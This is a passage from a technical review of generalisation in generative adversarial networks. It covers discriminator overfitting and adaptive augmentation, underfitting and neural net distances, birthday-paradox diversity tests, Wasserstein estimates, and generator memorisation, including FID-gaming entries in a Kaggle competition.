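The other measure, r_t, needs no validation set, which helps when data are scarce, but a high r_t can mean either that the discriminator has memorised the training images or that it is good at recognising real images in general. A discriminator that correctly accepts every real photograph, whether or not it was in the training set, has an r_t of 1 and an r_v close to 0. For StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, r_t and r_v were correlated closely enough that either worked as a control signal.

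### Adaptive augmentation as a test of the cause

The curves show that FID and the discriminator's behaviour deteriorate together, but not which causes the other. Karras and colleagues made it harder for the discriminator to memorise images without changing the architecture or the loss. They randomly shifted, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered every image before passing it to the discriminator.

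Ordinary data augmentation alters only the training images, so a GAN learns to produce altered images too. Karras and colleagues altered both real and generated images, including when updating the generator, which requires backpropagating through the alteration. If the alteration keeps different distributions different, the generator can match the altered real images only by producing the right originals. Rotating every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability fails this condition, because upright faces and sideways faces have the same distribution afterwards. If this random rotation is applied with probability 0.8, an upright face stays upright 40 percent of the time and takes each other orientation 20 percent of the time, so the original orientation can still be inferred from the frequencies. In their experiments, such alterations did not leak into the generated images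 as long as the probability of applying them stayed below about 0.8.

The right augmentation strength, p, depended on the amount of data and changed during training, so Karras and colleagues adjusted it using r_t. Training starts with p = 0. After every four batches, p goes up by about 0.0005 if r_t is above 0.6 and down by the same amount if it is below, so p can rise from 0 to 1 over about 500,000 images. An r_t of 0.6 means that the discriminator gives positive outputs for 80 percent of training images. This method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), gave better results than the best constant p from a grid search. A constant p tended to be too strong at the beginning and too weak at the end, as one would expect if memorisation builds up during training.

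With ADA, the FFHQ runs converged at every training set size, and the discriminator's outputs for real and generated images continued to overlap. The overlap alone proves little, because the controller is designed to hold r_t near its target, but the image scores provide independent evidence. The table gives the kernel Inception distance (KID), multiplied by 1,000, for models trained from scratch on small datasets. Lower scores are better. KID is an unbiased estimate of a squared maximum mean discrepancy, which makes it more reliable than FID for so few images.

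| Dataset | Training images | StyleGAN2 | With ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue under the microscope | 1,944 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Cats | about 5,000 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Wild animals | about 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

Factors other than the number of images also matter. The three animal sets are the same size, but the score without ADA is more than ten times worse for dogs than for wild animals. ADA also improved the FID on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small images, from 8.32 to 5.33 without class labels, so a widely used benchmark had provided too little training data.

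Two findings suggest that augmentation helps by reducing overfitting rather than for some other reason, such as slowing the discriminator by making its task harder. First, augmentation helped most with 2,000 images, less with 10,000, and did harm with 140,000, whereas a benefit from slowing the discriminator should not disappear with more data. Second, Karras and colleagues found that ADA gave significantly better results than other ways of restraining the discriminator, such as spectral normalisation, a gradient penalty, and dropout controlled by the same adaptive algorithm.

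Shrinking the discriminator did not work either. They scaled the number of feature maps in every layer by a common factor, with three runs per setting, and found that a smaller discriminator was generally harmful and still overfitted, which agrees with BigGAN's results. Rademacher bounds improve as the class F shrinks, but the generator also depends on the discriminator's ability to detect flaws in its images.

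ADA has limits on the smallest training sets. With 2,000 images, the augmentation probability p rose beyond the safe range, and FID began to worsen once p passed about 0.5. With 1,000 images, ADA achieved the same FID as a hypothetical generator that copies the training set, so FID cannot distinguish new images from copies at that size.

### Whether the discriminator needs to generalise

Brock and colleagues consider memorisation consistent with the discriminator's role, "which is not explicitly to generalize" but to distil the training data and give the generator a useful signal. Karras and colleagues, by contrast, write that when the discriminator overfits, its feedback to the generator "becomes meaningless" and training starts to diverge.

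BigGAN supports Brock and colleagues' view, since it became the best ImageNet generator of its time with a discriminator that had memorised nearly all of its training set. Its images were not copies, since the training images nearest to them were visibly different. Brock and colleagues could prevent training from collapsing by restraining the discriminator, but this made the images much worse. A gradient penalty of the standard strength lowered the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, by 45 percent. They got the best results by restraining the discriminator less and stopping training before the collapse.

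In another experiment, they froze one network shortly before collapse and continued to train the other. With the generator frozen, the discriminator remained stable and its loss slowly fell towards zero. With the discriminator frozen, the generator collapsed at once and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. The generator evidently needs a discriminator that keeps adapting to it, not just one that classifies well at one moment.

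Karras and colleagues examined the gradients that the generator received and found that, without augmentation, these became very simple over time. The discriminator came to rely on a few features, and the generator could score well with images that otherwise made no sense. With ADA, the gradients stayed detailed.

Both accounts can be right if we treat a discriminator's output as a general part, which depends on whether an image looks real, plus a bonus for images it has memorised. Unseen real images receive only the general part. As long as that part ranks them above generated images, a generator that follows it will produce more realistic images, however large the bonus is. If BigGAN's discriminator accepted 5 percent of generated images, a version of r_v computed from its acceptance rates would be (0.98 − 0.52)/(0.98 − 0.05), or about 0.5. About half of the gap between training and generated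 images would then come from memorisation, and the rest from the general part. In the small FFHQ runs, the scores of validation images moved towards those of generated images, so r_v moved towards 1 and the general part shrank.

This reading fits the published numbers but remains a conjecture for BigGAN, because the 5 percent is an assumption. Also, the generator follows the discriminator's slope at the generated images, and an average score does not determine that slope. A direct test would track r_v and image quality together in a model of BigGAN's size.

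### Results from 2025 and 2026

De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, retrained well-known GANs on small subsets of public datasets. For StyleGAN2, they compared training without augmentation, with ADA, and with DiffAugment, a similar 2020 method that does not adapt its strength. The table shows the FID scores.

| Training images | No augmentation | ADA | DiffAugment |
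|---|---|---|---|
| 119 faces | 207.88 | 37.71 | 53.83 |
| 1,127 faces | 183.98 | 16.67 | 42.83 |
| 19,451 faces | 18.43 | 12.24 | 11.44 |
| 120 scenes | 274.14 | 233.99 | 250.88 |
| 1,200 scenes | 90.56 | 59.79 | 62.86 |
| 14,735 scenes | 21.08 | 16.09 | 16.22 |

A model trained on 1,127 faces with ADA reached a slightly better FID than one trained on 19,451 faces without it. Augmentation improved the face models much more than the scene models, which De Mitri and colleagues attribute to the simpler composition of faces. Their sample images are less encouraging than the scores, since they show mode collapse at 119 faces even with ADA. For BigGAN, DiffAugment improved FID in three of four settings, but with 119 faces it worsened FID from 278.97 to 390.61.

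The benchmark confirms that GANs still fail on small datasets and that augmenting the discriminator's inputs usually helps. It doesn't report discriminator scores on held-out images, so it can't show how much of each failure comes from an overfitted discriminator. De Mitri and colleagues also use "overfitting" for a network that can only reproduce its training samples, which describes a generator rather than a discriminator. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which now covers 233 papers, uses the term with the same ambiguity.

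One result in that survey concerns the discriminator. A 2018 study of transfer learning, in which a GAN starts from weights learned on a larger dataset, found that transferring the discriminator mattered more than transferring the generator, though transferring both worked best. A discriminator that already has general visual features has less need to rely on the peculiarities of a few training images. Transfer delays overfitting but does not prevent it. In the 2020 experiments of Karras and colleagues, transferred models quickly reached a reasonable FID on small datasets and then got worse, unless ADA was active.

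In *ZeroDiff++*, Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2026) studied GANs that generate lists of 2,048 image features instead of pictures, to train a classifier for categories without any example photographs. They tracked the gap between the discriminator's average output on training features and its average output on held-out features from the same categories. For a standard model of this kind, the gap grew throughout training and was larger with less data, despite a gradient penalty. The scores have no fixed scale, so part of the growth could come from the outputs as a whole getting larger. Dividing the gap by the training score, as r_v does, would show whether it does.

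Their remedy is to add a discriminator that sees noised inputs. Each feature vector x becomes √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a is between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian. Their Theorem V.3 bounds the difference between a 1-Lipschitz discriminator's average outputs on training and validation data. Without noise, the bound is W(P_train, P_validation), the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. With noise, the bound is √a times that distance, so it is half as large at a = 0.25.

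A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, and the factor √a comes entirely from shrinking the inputs. Multiplying every feature by ½ without adding noise would halve the bound, but it would also halve the largest possible score difference between real and generated data, so the share of the score lost on unseen data need not change. Any protection against overfitting must come from the noise blurring individual training points into their neighbours, an effect that the theorem allows for but does not measure.

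The experiments are more favourable. On AWA2, a set of animal photographs, the full method reached a combined accuracy on familiar and new categories of 92.3 percent with all the training data and 91.9 percent with 30 percent of it. An older GAN method's accuracy fell from 57.8 percent with 30 percent of the data to 35.7 percent with 10 percent. The new method combines noised inputs with four other changes, including adaptation to unlabelled test images, so its robustness can't be attributed to the noise alone. In a narrower comparison, a loss that makes the discriminators learn from each other, with one of them working on noised inputs, clearly reduced the ordinary discriminator's gap.

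When a GAN is used to speed up a diffusion model, the risk of the discriminator overfitting depends on where its "real" examples come from. If the slow diffusion model supplies them, developers can keep generating new ones, and a discriminator that never sees the same image twice has no fixed set of images to memorise. But generating these images takes a lot of compute, so developers may prefer to reuse a fixed pool. A discriminator trained on a reused pool, or on a small collection of photographs, can memorise it, as StyleGAN2's did with a few thousand faces.

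## Underfitting in the discriminator

A discriminator can also fail by missing ways in which generated images differ from real ones. Adlam and colleagues find this harder to define than overfitting. They propose comparing two distances, which for a Wasserstein GAN are the Wasserstein distance W and the neural net distance d_F that replaces it in training. If the discriminator networks in the class F have too little capacity, W(P_r, P_g) may be much larger than d_F(P_r, P_g), where P_r and P_g are the real and generated distributions. They argue that this corresponds to underfitting, but they set no threshold for "much larger".

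### Two sources of the shortfall

Training returns one discriminator f̃, and its true score L_f̃(P_r, P_g) may lie below d_F(P_r, P_g). If every network in F is 1-Lipschitz, the total shortfall splits into two parts, and neither can be negative:

W − L_f̃ = (W − d_F) + (d_F − L_f̃)

The first part is large when F is too small. The second is large when training does not find the best member of F.

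Suppose the real data are the numbers −1 and +1, each half of the time, and the generator always outputs 0. All the generated mass must move a distance of 1 to match the real data, so W = 1. If F contains only linear functions wx with a slope of at most 1, the real and generated averages are both 0 for every w, so d_F = 0. A single ReLU unit, max(x, 0), has a real average of 0.5 and a generated average of 0. No other single unit with slope at most 1 gives a larger difference, so d_F = 0.5 for single units. Two units can form max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|, which has a real average of 1 and a generated average of 0, so d_F = W.

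Training may still miss this solution. If the two units start as max(x − 2, 0) and max(−x − 2, 0), both output 0 at every data point, and small changes to their weights don't change this. The gradient is therefore zero, and the score stays at 0 although d_F is 1.

The second part of the shortfall also grows when f̃ memorises its training images, because its score on the true distributions is then low. A low score on fresh data can therefore come from either memorising or underfitting. The training score distinguishes the two, because memorising raises it and underfitting lowers it, as in a classifier. Adlam and colleagues saw signs of an optimisation shortfall in their own GANs, where a second discriminator with the same architecture and no influence on the generator scored higher than the original.

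### A small distance with little variety

When the discriminator class F is too small, it may not distinguish a distribution from a limited sample of its points. Arora and colleagues show in their Corollary 3.2 that if P̂ puts equal weight on m points drawn from a distribution P, and m meets the sample-size condition of their Theorem 3.1, then d_F(P, P̂) is at most ε with probability at least 1 − exp(−p), where p is the number of discriminator parameters. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the condition requires about p/ε² points.

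The corollary follows almost immediately, because d_F(P_r, P̂_r) equals the uniform gap U_r when F contains the reverse of each of its functions. A small U_r guarantees both that the discriminator generalises and that it cannot tell the real distribution from a sample of it. For the class of single ReLU units, the earlier bound on U_r at 50,000 images was 0.028, compared with a largest possible distance of 1.41. Discriminators in this class could therefore barely distinguish a generator that outputs only those 50,000 images from the real distribution.

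Giving the discriminator more real images does not help, because the inequality already concerns the full distribution P. The m points also need not come from the training set, so a generator could produce only 50,000 photographs and a search for copied training images would not reveal the problem.

The corollary is much less worrying for large networks, though. For a million parameters at ε = 0.1, the theorem requires 1.6 billion samples, and a collection that large does not lack variety. Smaller collections might also fool such a network, but the corollary does not prove that they can. Networks with over a million parameters can fit random labels on 50,000 images, so some network in the class can separate a fixed set of 50,000 images from the rest of the distribution. This does not show that training would find that network, or that the generator would benefit if it did.

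*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) limits the generator instead. It constructs discriminator classes for which d_F tracks the Wasserstein distance whenever both distributions come from a given family, such as mixtures of Gaussians, exponential families or the outputs of invertible neural networks. For example, suppose the family consists of Gaussians that share a covariance and differ only in their means. The Wasserstein distance between two of them is the distance between their means, and the best linear discriminator with slope 1 attains exactly that. Linear functions therefore do not underfit here, although they failed completely on the points −1, 0 and +1. Whether a class is large enough thus depends on both the generator and the data. The guarantee requires the real data to fit the family, which is a strong assumption for photographs.

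### Counting images with the birthday paradox

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether trained GANs lack variety. Their test relied on the birthday paradox, which is that among 23 people, two share a birthday more often than not. More generally, if a distribution is uniform over N items, a sample of about √N items is likely to contain a duplicate. They generated a batch of s images, used a program to flag the 20 most similar pairs, and inspected those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If batches of size s contained a duplicate at least half the time, they estimated that the generator produced about s² different images.

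On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, half of the batches from the convolutional model DCGAN contained duplicates at s = 400, which suggests about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI, a GAN that also trains a network to map images back to noise, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests about a million faces. The s² rule gives generous estimates, since a uniform distribution over N faces reaches a 50 percent chance of a duplicate at a batch size of 1.18√N. By that formula, DCGAN's count is nearer 115,000. Arora and Zhang found duplicates in 90 percent of DCGAN batches of 640, which suggests about 89,000.

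For CIFAR-10 they tested a Stacked GAN, then the best model on that data set, one class at a time. For cars and frogs, batches of only 50 were enough to find duplicates, which suggests the model produced about 2,500 distinct images per class, although each class has 6,000 real ones. Aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed batches of 500. The training images nearest to the duplicates looked quite different from them, so the model had not simply memorised its data.

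Arora and Zhang then varied only the discriminator, training DCGANs whose discriminators had between 16 and 128 channels in the first layer, a 64-fold range in size. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. The growth agrees with the p/ε² scaling of the corollary. They called this a crude first test and suggested that the plateau might mean the discriminator needs more depth as well as more width.

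The test has known weaknesses, some of which Arora and Zhang pointed out. If a generator produces one image 10 percent of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate with probability 0.61, and the s² rule gives a support of 400 although the true support is unlimited. The test therefore measures how concentrated the distribution is, which is still useful because such concentration is a defect. Something similar happened with GANs trained on bedroom photographs. The closest pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples.

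*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday theorem assumes uniform sampling and that a continuous distribution never produces exact duplicates, so the result depends on what counts as a near-duplicate. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced human inspection with FaceNet, a face-recognition network. It reported about 60,000 distinct faces for its own model, three times its training set of 20,000. For DCGAN and ALI it lists 0.8 and 5 times the training set, the same ratios as Arora and Zhang's counts. Comparing ratios favours models with small training sets, since DCGAN has a lower ratio than the new model but more distinct faces, at 160,000.

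With face recognition, the test also counts distinct people rather than distinct images. CelebA shows about 11,000 people. If each person appeared equally often and FaceNet recognised every match, a batch of about 124 real photographs would have a 50% chance of containing the same person twice. The s² rule would then give the real data a support of about 15,000. A comparison with real photographs under the same criterion is therefore needed to tell whether a generator lacks variety, and the published counts do not include one.

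### What a small neural net distance controls

The examples so far concern distances that are small but not zero. When the distance is exactly zero, Theorem 2.2 of Zhang and colleagues guarantees that the distributions are equal, even if the discriminators are single ReLU units. Sigmoid and tanh units with bounded weights lack this guarantee, because sums of them cannot approximate some continuous functions.

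Zhang and colleagues then measured how much control a small, non-zero distance gives. Suppose a function g is a weighted sum of functions in F, plus a constant. Their Proposition 2.6 bounds the difference in g's average between the two distributions by

‖g‖ · d_F(P_r, P_g),

where ‖g‖ is the smallest total of absolute weights that can build g. In the example with the points −1, 0 and +1, |x| is the sum of two ReLU units, so ‖g‖ = 2. The single-unit distance is 0.5, and the bound of 2 × 0.5 = 1 equals the true difference. If F already contained |x|, the norm would be 1 and the distance itself would be 1. This is why larger networks help even when single units can, in principle, separate any two distributions.

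Most Lipschitz functions are not finite sums of ReLU units, so the second step is to approximate them with such sums. If a sum with total weight r is within e(r) of a Lipschitz function g everywhere, then g's average differs between the two distributions by at most 2e(r) + r · d_F. Increasing r reduces the first term but increases the second. For single ReLU units in d dimensions, e(r) falls only like r^(−2/(d+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. At this rate, halving e(r) in 3,072 dimensions requires multiplying r by more than 2^1536.

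Choosing the best r gives Corollary 2.8, the bound with the exponent 2/(d + 3) that rules out almost nothing for small colour images. It applies to the bounded Lipschitz distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any function whose slope and size are both at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d_F = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.1 in one dimension and 0.49 in ten. This is an upper bound for one very small class, so it doesn't show that practical discriminators are equally weak. A larger F strengthens the guarantee but also raises the Rademacher complexity.

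Control over likelihood is harder still. Likelihood is the probability density that a model assigns to data, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real distribution to the model measures how far its average logarithm falls short of the best possible. Zhang and colleagues start from an identity:

KL(P_r‖P_g) + KL(P_g‖P_r) = E_{x∼P_r}[h(x)] − E_{x∼P_g}[h(x)], with h = log(P_r/P_g).

The right-hand side is the score of a discriminator equal to the logarithm of the density ratio. If h is a weighted sum of functions in F, the same argument as before bounds both divergences by ‖h‖ · d_F.

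Two Gaussians on a line show how large ‖h‖ can get. Suppose both have standard deviation 1 and their means differ by 0.1. The linear discriminators give a distance of 0.1, h is a line with slope 0.1, and the two divergences add up to 0.01. If both standard deviations are 0.01 instead, with the same means, the distance is still 0.1, but h has a slope of 1,000 and the divergences add up to 100.

Corollary 3.5 turns this into a bound on the trained model's Kullback-Leibler divergence. It requires that the real distribution and every generator in G have positive densities, and that every log density ratio be a weighted sum of functions in F with a bounded norm. A larger G therefore calls for a larger F, unlike with the neural net distance. Image distributions concentrate near thin surfaces, like the narrow Gaussians, so the norm is likely to be very large or infinite. Zhang and colleagues offer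 this as a partial explanation for why test likelihood got worse while the GAN loss improved in two 2017 studies.

### Whether Wasserstein is the right yardstick

Adlam and colleagues' definition is based on the assumption that a discriminator is better when its distance is closer to W. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019) tested this assumption in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* Besides weight clipping and the gradient penalty, they used the c-transform, which drops the Lipschitz constraint on f. The score of each generated image y is the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ − f(x) over the real images x in the batch. This automatically keeps the scores of real and generated images consistent with the transport cost.

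Small discriminators were trained for 500 steps on two sets of 512 CIFAR-10 images. An exact solver computed a Wasserstein distance of 24.78 between the sets.

| Method | Estimate, batches of 64 | Estimate, all 512 images at once |
|---|---|---|
| c-transform | 24.16 | 24.77 |
| Gradient penalty | 3.59 | 11.10 |
| Weight clipping | 2.34 | 4.00 |

When Mallasto and colleagues trained full GANs on CelebA, the c-transform estimated the true distances between batches almost exactly, far more accurately than the other methods did. But the GANs trained with it generated blurry faces that resembled averages of groups of faces. The gradient penalty produced the best images.

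Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, repeated the comparison at higher resolution with a stronger architecture and got the same result. They also tested the gradient penalty on an easier task, with two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 300,000 discriminator updates. The true distance between the sets was 41.21, and the estimates were about ten times too small after they were divided by the discriminator's steepest slope.

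These numbers measure the distance between samples, whereas the definition of underfitting concerns the distributions, so they are not good evidence of severe underfitting. In both experiments the two sets came from CIFAR-10. If the split was random, the underlying distributions are identical and their true distance is 0, so all of the 24.78 comes from finite sampling. A discriminator that gives 3.59 is then closer to the true distance than one that gives 24.16. Stanczuk and colleagues provide clearer evidence from an experiment with a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, where 1,000 points are enough to estimate the true distance well. At the end of training, that distance was 6.92 times the normalised loss, so the discriminator did underfit by the definition.

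Finite sampling also explains some of the blur. Stanczuk and colleagues measured the distance from random batches of real CelebA faces to three fixed batches. On average, the fixed batch of real faces was further away than one that repeated the average face (47.91) or one made of cluster centres (39.44). They proved that no distribution on the same number of points has a smaller Wasserstein distance to the data than the centres of an optimal clustering. Accurately minimising the distance between small batches can therefore lead a generator to produce averages.

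Sampling may not be the only cause of the blurry images. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that needs far fewer samples, and the images remained blurry. They attribute the blur to the pixel-by-pixel distance underlying all these measures, under which a photograph can be closer to an unrelated picture than to a slightly altered copy of itself. This explanation is a conjecture. A perfect generator has a true Wasserstein distance of 0 under any distance between images, so the choice of distance matters only for imperfect generators, though in practice all generators are imperfect.

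A discriminator can also misestimate the distance between the real and generated distributions and still be useful, because the generator only uses its gradient. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022) tested Wasserstein solvers on pairs of distributions with known solutions. None estimated the transport cost precisely, but the gradients they recovered correlated positively with the true ones even in high dimensions.

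W is thus a poor absolute standard for images, but underfitting can still be defined by comparing discriminator classes. A class F underfits relative to a larger class F′ if d_F is much smaller than d_F′ and training against F′ gives a better generator. The second condition excludes the c-transform, which gave a higher and more accurate score but worse images.

### When data are plentiful

Image quality can reveal this kind of underfitting without any estimate of W. If weakening the discriminator makes the images worse when there is plenty of data, the discriminator was not too strong. Augmentation hides detail from the discriminator. In 2020, Karras and colleagues found that every category of augmentation they tried, from small shifts to added noise, did harm with 140,000 faces. In a 2025 benchmark by De Mitri and colleagues, augmentation still helped with 19,451 faces. The point where it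 starts to do harm probably lies between those two sizes, although the experiments differ in other ways.

In *Improving GANs with A Dynamic Discriminator*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained StyleGAN2 on the same face collection with a discriminator of full width, one of half width, one that grew from half to full width during training, and one that shrank from full to half. The generator was the same throughout. The table shows FID.

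| Discriminator width | 100 images | 2,000 images | 140,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 179.21 | 78.82 | 3.75 |
| Half | 137.31 | 63.36 | 4.73 |
| Growing | 181.03 | 63.16 | 3.53 |
| Shrinking | 50.37 | 23.47 | 3.74 |

Halving the discriminator's width made the images worse with 140,000 training faces and better with 2,000 or fewer. This would be expected if the narrow network underfits the large set and the wide one overfits the small sets. However, Karras and colleagues had found that smaller discriminators were generally harmful on limited data. The half-width scores of 63 and 137 are still very poor, so a smaller discriminator did not cure overfitting in either paper.

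The result for the growing discriminator is harder to interpret. This discriminator beat the full-width one at 140,000 images, though it had less capacity for most of the run and never had more. Its advantage must come from how training went, which points to the optimiser rather than the size of F. Yang and colleagues suggest that the standard network may have redundant parameters and that growing it may help to train it sufficiently. The shrinking discriminator uses a random part of the network at each step, so its gains on small sets may come as much from that randomness as from the lower width.

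Growing the discriminator also helped on much larger datasets. FID improved from 4.44 to 3.87 on 126,000 church images, from 6.20 to 5.33 on 818,000 bridge images, and from 5.65 to 4.01 on three million bedroom images. Memorisation is unlikely to be the limit with three million images, so the improvement on bedrooms is the best sign that a standard discriminator underfits. Yang and colleagues did not report discriminator scores on held-out images or try a discriminator wider than the standard one, so their results do not show whether the standard discriminator is itself too small.

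What counts as plentiful data also depends on the task. StyleNeRF is a GAN that generates faces consistent from several viewpoints, and it uses the same discriminator as StyleGAN2. Yang and colleagues found that shrinking this discriminator worked better than growing it, even with all 140,000 faces, and improved FID from 8.13 to 7.60.

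## Overfitting in the generator

A generator never receives the real images, but its discriminator is trained on a finite set of them. Training can therefore move the generator closer to that set and further from the distribution it was drawn from. Adlam and colleagues say a generator overfits when it lowers the distance between the samples, d(P̂_r, P̂_g), while raising the distance between the true distributions, d(P_r, P_g). Equivalently, they say the generalisation gap grows faster than the sample distance falls.

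Suppose the sample distance falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while the true distance rises from 0.35 to 0.40. The gap between them grows by 0.15, from 0.05 to 0.20. This is more than the 0.10 fall in the sample distance, so the generator overfits. If the true distance instead falls from 0.35 to 0.32, the gap grows by only 0.07. The generator has then moved closer to the real distribution, though by less than the fall in the sample distance.

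### An exact copy of the training set

The memorising generator from the million-point example is the extreme case of overfitting. Its distance from the training data is 0, the smallest possible, but its distance from the true distribution is 0.999 when every 0/1 function is allowed.

By Adlam and colleagues' definition, whether a generator that copies the training set has overfitted depends on what it produced before. A generator that outputs static is at distance 1 from both the training data and the real distribution. If it learns to copy the training set, its distance from the real distribution falls to 0.999, so it has improved very slightly and has not overfitted. The result also depends on the discriminator class, because a small class can hardly distinguish a training set from the distribution it came from, which puts the copy close to distance 0 from the real distribution.

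### Mode collapse, near-copying and a fooled discriminator

Overfitting can occur without copying or loss of variety. Suppose half of all real pictures show cats and half show dogs, but a training set of 100 pictures happens to contain 58 cats. A generator that initially draws cats and dogs in equal numbers shifts during training to 58 percent cats, though every picture it draws is still new. If the discriminators can only tell cats from dogs, the generator's distance from the training set falls from 0.08 to 0, while its distance from the real distribution rises from 0 to 0.08.

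Mode collapse can occur without overfitting. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, describe real data that are an equal mixture of two Gaussians and a generator that reproduces one of them perfectly. Half of the distribution is missing, but the generated points lie no closer to the training points than fresh real points from the same Gaussian do. With a discriminator that tells the two Gaussians apart, the generator's distance from both the training data and the true distribution is about 0.5, so there is hardly any gap between the two distances.

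Copying can also occur without mode collapse, and without overfitting as Adlam and colleagues define it. In the million-point example, a generator could output static 10 percent of the time and fresh draws from the real distribution otherwise. Suppose training then replaces the static with copies of the 1,000 training points. With every 0/1 function allowed, the distance from the training set falls from 0.999 to 0.899, and the true distance falls from 0.1 to 0.0999. One output in ten is now a copy, but the generator still covers all million points and has not moved away from the real distribution.

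A generator may also learn to fool only its current discriminator. Suppose the real data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the discriminator is f(x) = x. If the generator's samples are spread evenly between −3 and 1, their average score is 1 lower than that of the real data. If the generator widens its range to between −3 and 3, the average scores become equal, but the Wasserstein distance from the real data is 1 in both cases. A new discriminator, f(x) = −|x|, would again score the generated samples 1 lower on average. The generator has neither copied training examples nor lost variety.

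In GANs with narrow discriminators, Adlam and colleagues found that the generator brought its loss to zero without lowering the score of a second discriminator that had no influence on the generator. They suggest that this "could be viewed as a type of overfitting", like a classifier that lowers its loss at the expense of accuracy. This behavior does not meet their own definition of overfitting, which requires a smaller distance from the training data and not just a lower score from one discriminator.

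Memorisation is also hard to classify in models trained without a discriminator. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by van den Burg and Williams of probabilistic models such as variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress images into short codes and reconstruct them. They found that memorisation differs fundamentally from both mode collapse and overfitting, and that common nearest-neighbour tests miss it.

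### Beating a memorised training set

In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz propose a minimum standard for a useful generative model. It should come closer to the real distribution than the training set does:

d(P_r, P_g) < d(P_r, P̂_r).

Whether any model can meet this standard depends on the divergence, and they argue that a suitable divergence must require a large sample from the model to estimate. Suppose m generated images are always enough to estimate a divergence to within ε. Take any generator, store m² of its outputs, and build a second generator that only repeats those. A batch of m images from the second generator has a probability of about 0.61 of containing no repeats, and a batch without repeats looks exactly like one from the original generator. The estimate from that batch must be within ε of both generators' true divergences,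 so the two divergences differ by less than 2ε.

If the original generator is the real distribution and the stored outputs are a training set of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's, then m is about 224. If 224 images are enough to estimate a divergence accurately, a model that copies the training set gets a nearly perfect score, and other models can score only slightly better.

The required sample must also be small enough to generate. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz consider 50 million images from a typical GAN practical to generate, but the Wasserstein distance would need far more, so they use a neural net divergence. They train a convolutional discriminator from scratch to separate held-out real images from about 25 million generated ones, and use its final score as the distance. If the generator only repeats a small set of images, the discriminator learns to recognise them and the distance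 increases, so the discriminator's tendency to memorise helps detect a generator with too little variety.

They tested the idea with a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10. The table gives scores for the GAN and for a copy of the training set on two metrics, the neural net divergence and FID, which compares the means and covariances of image features. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | GAN | Copy of the training set |
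|---|---|---|
| FID, against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID, against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Neural net divergence, against training images | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| Neural net divergence, against test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Even on test images, the copy's FID is almost seven times better than the GAN's, though the GAN is about 12 percent better on the same images by the neural net divergence. The two models trained by maximum likelihood scored 16.17 and 18.11, so they did not meet the standard.

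Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz also asked how many real images a generator would have to memorise to beat a well-trained GAN. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 32 images were enough under the Inception Score and 1,024 under FID, while the neural net divergence required more than a million. When they cut the divergence's discriminator to a quarter of its channels, the number fell to 32,768, so this measure can also miss a lack of variety if its discriminator is too small.

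In a further experiment, they trained a GAN with 18 million parameters on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and recomputed the divergence every 2,000 steps. They found a substantial gap between the divergence from the training images and the divergence from the test images, which they describe as overfitting. But the divergence from the test images kept falling throughout training, so the GAN did not overfit in Adlam and colleagues' sense.

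### Copying to win a competition

Contestants have exploited FID's preference for copies. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a Kaggle competition in which 924 teams generated pictures of dogs after training on 20,579 photographs. Some of the more than 11,000 submissions were GANs built to memorise. Their makers trained a discriminator on the training photographs alone, so that it learned to recognise only those. They then froze it and trained the generator against it, using one input code for each photograph. These GANs reached top-tier FID scores, and the organisers eventually banned them.

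To find such entries, the organisers measured how far each generated image was from its nearest training image in the feature space of an image classifier. If the average distance was below a threshold, they divided the FID by that distance, so an average distance of 0.1 made the score ten times worse.

Among the 500 best legitimate entries, FID and distance from the training images had a correlation above 0.95. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that GANs often memorise unintentionally. They expect some correlation, since better images generally lie closer to real photographs, but note that it persisted among the top 100 entries, whose quality people could barely tell apart. Distances from held-out photographs would help settle the question. If images from better models came just as close to those, the correlation would reflect quality and not memorisation.

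### Noisy copies

A neural net divergence can also reward copying. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, built a generator that picks a stored image at random and adds a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel. They stored between 1,000 and 60,000 MNIST digits and used a network with three hidden layers to measure the divergence between the generator's output and 10,000 test digits.

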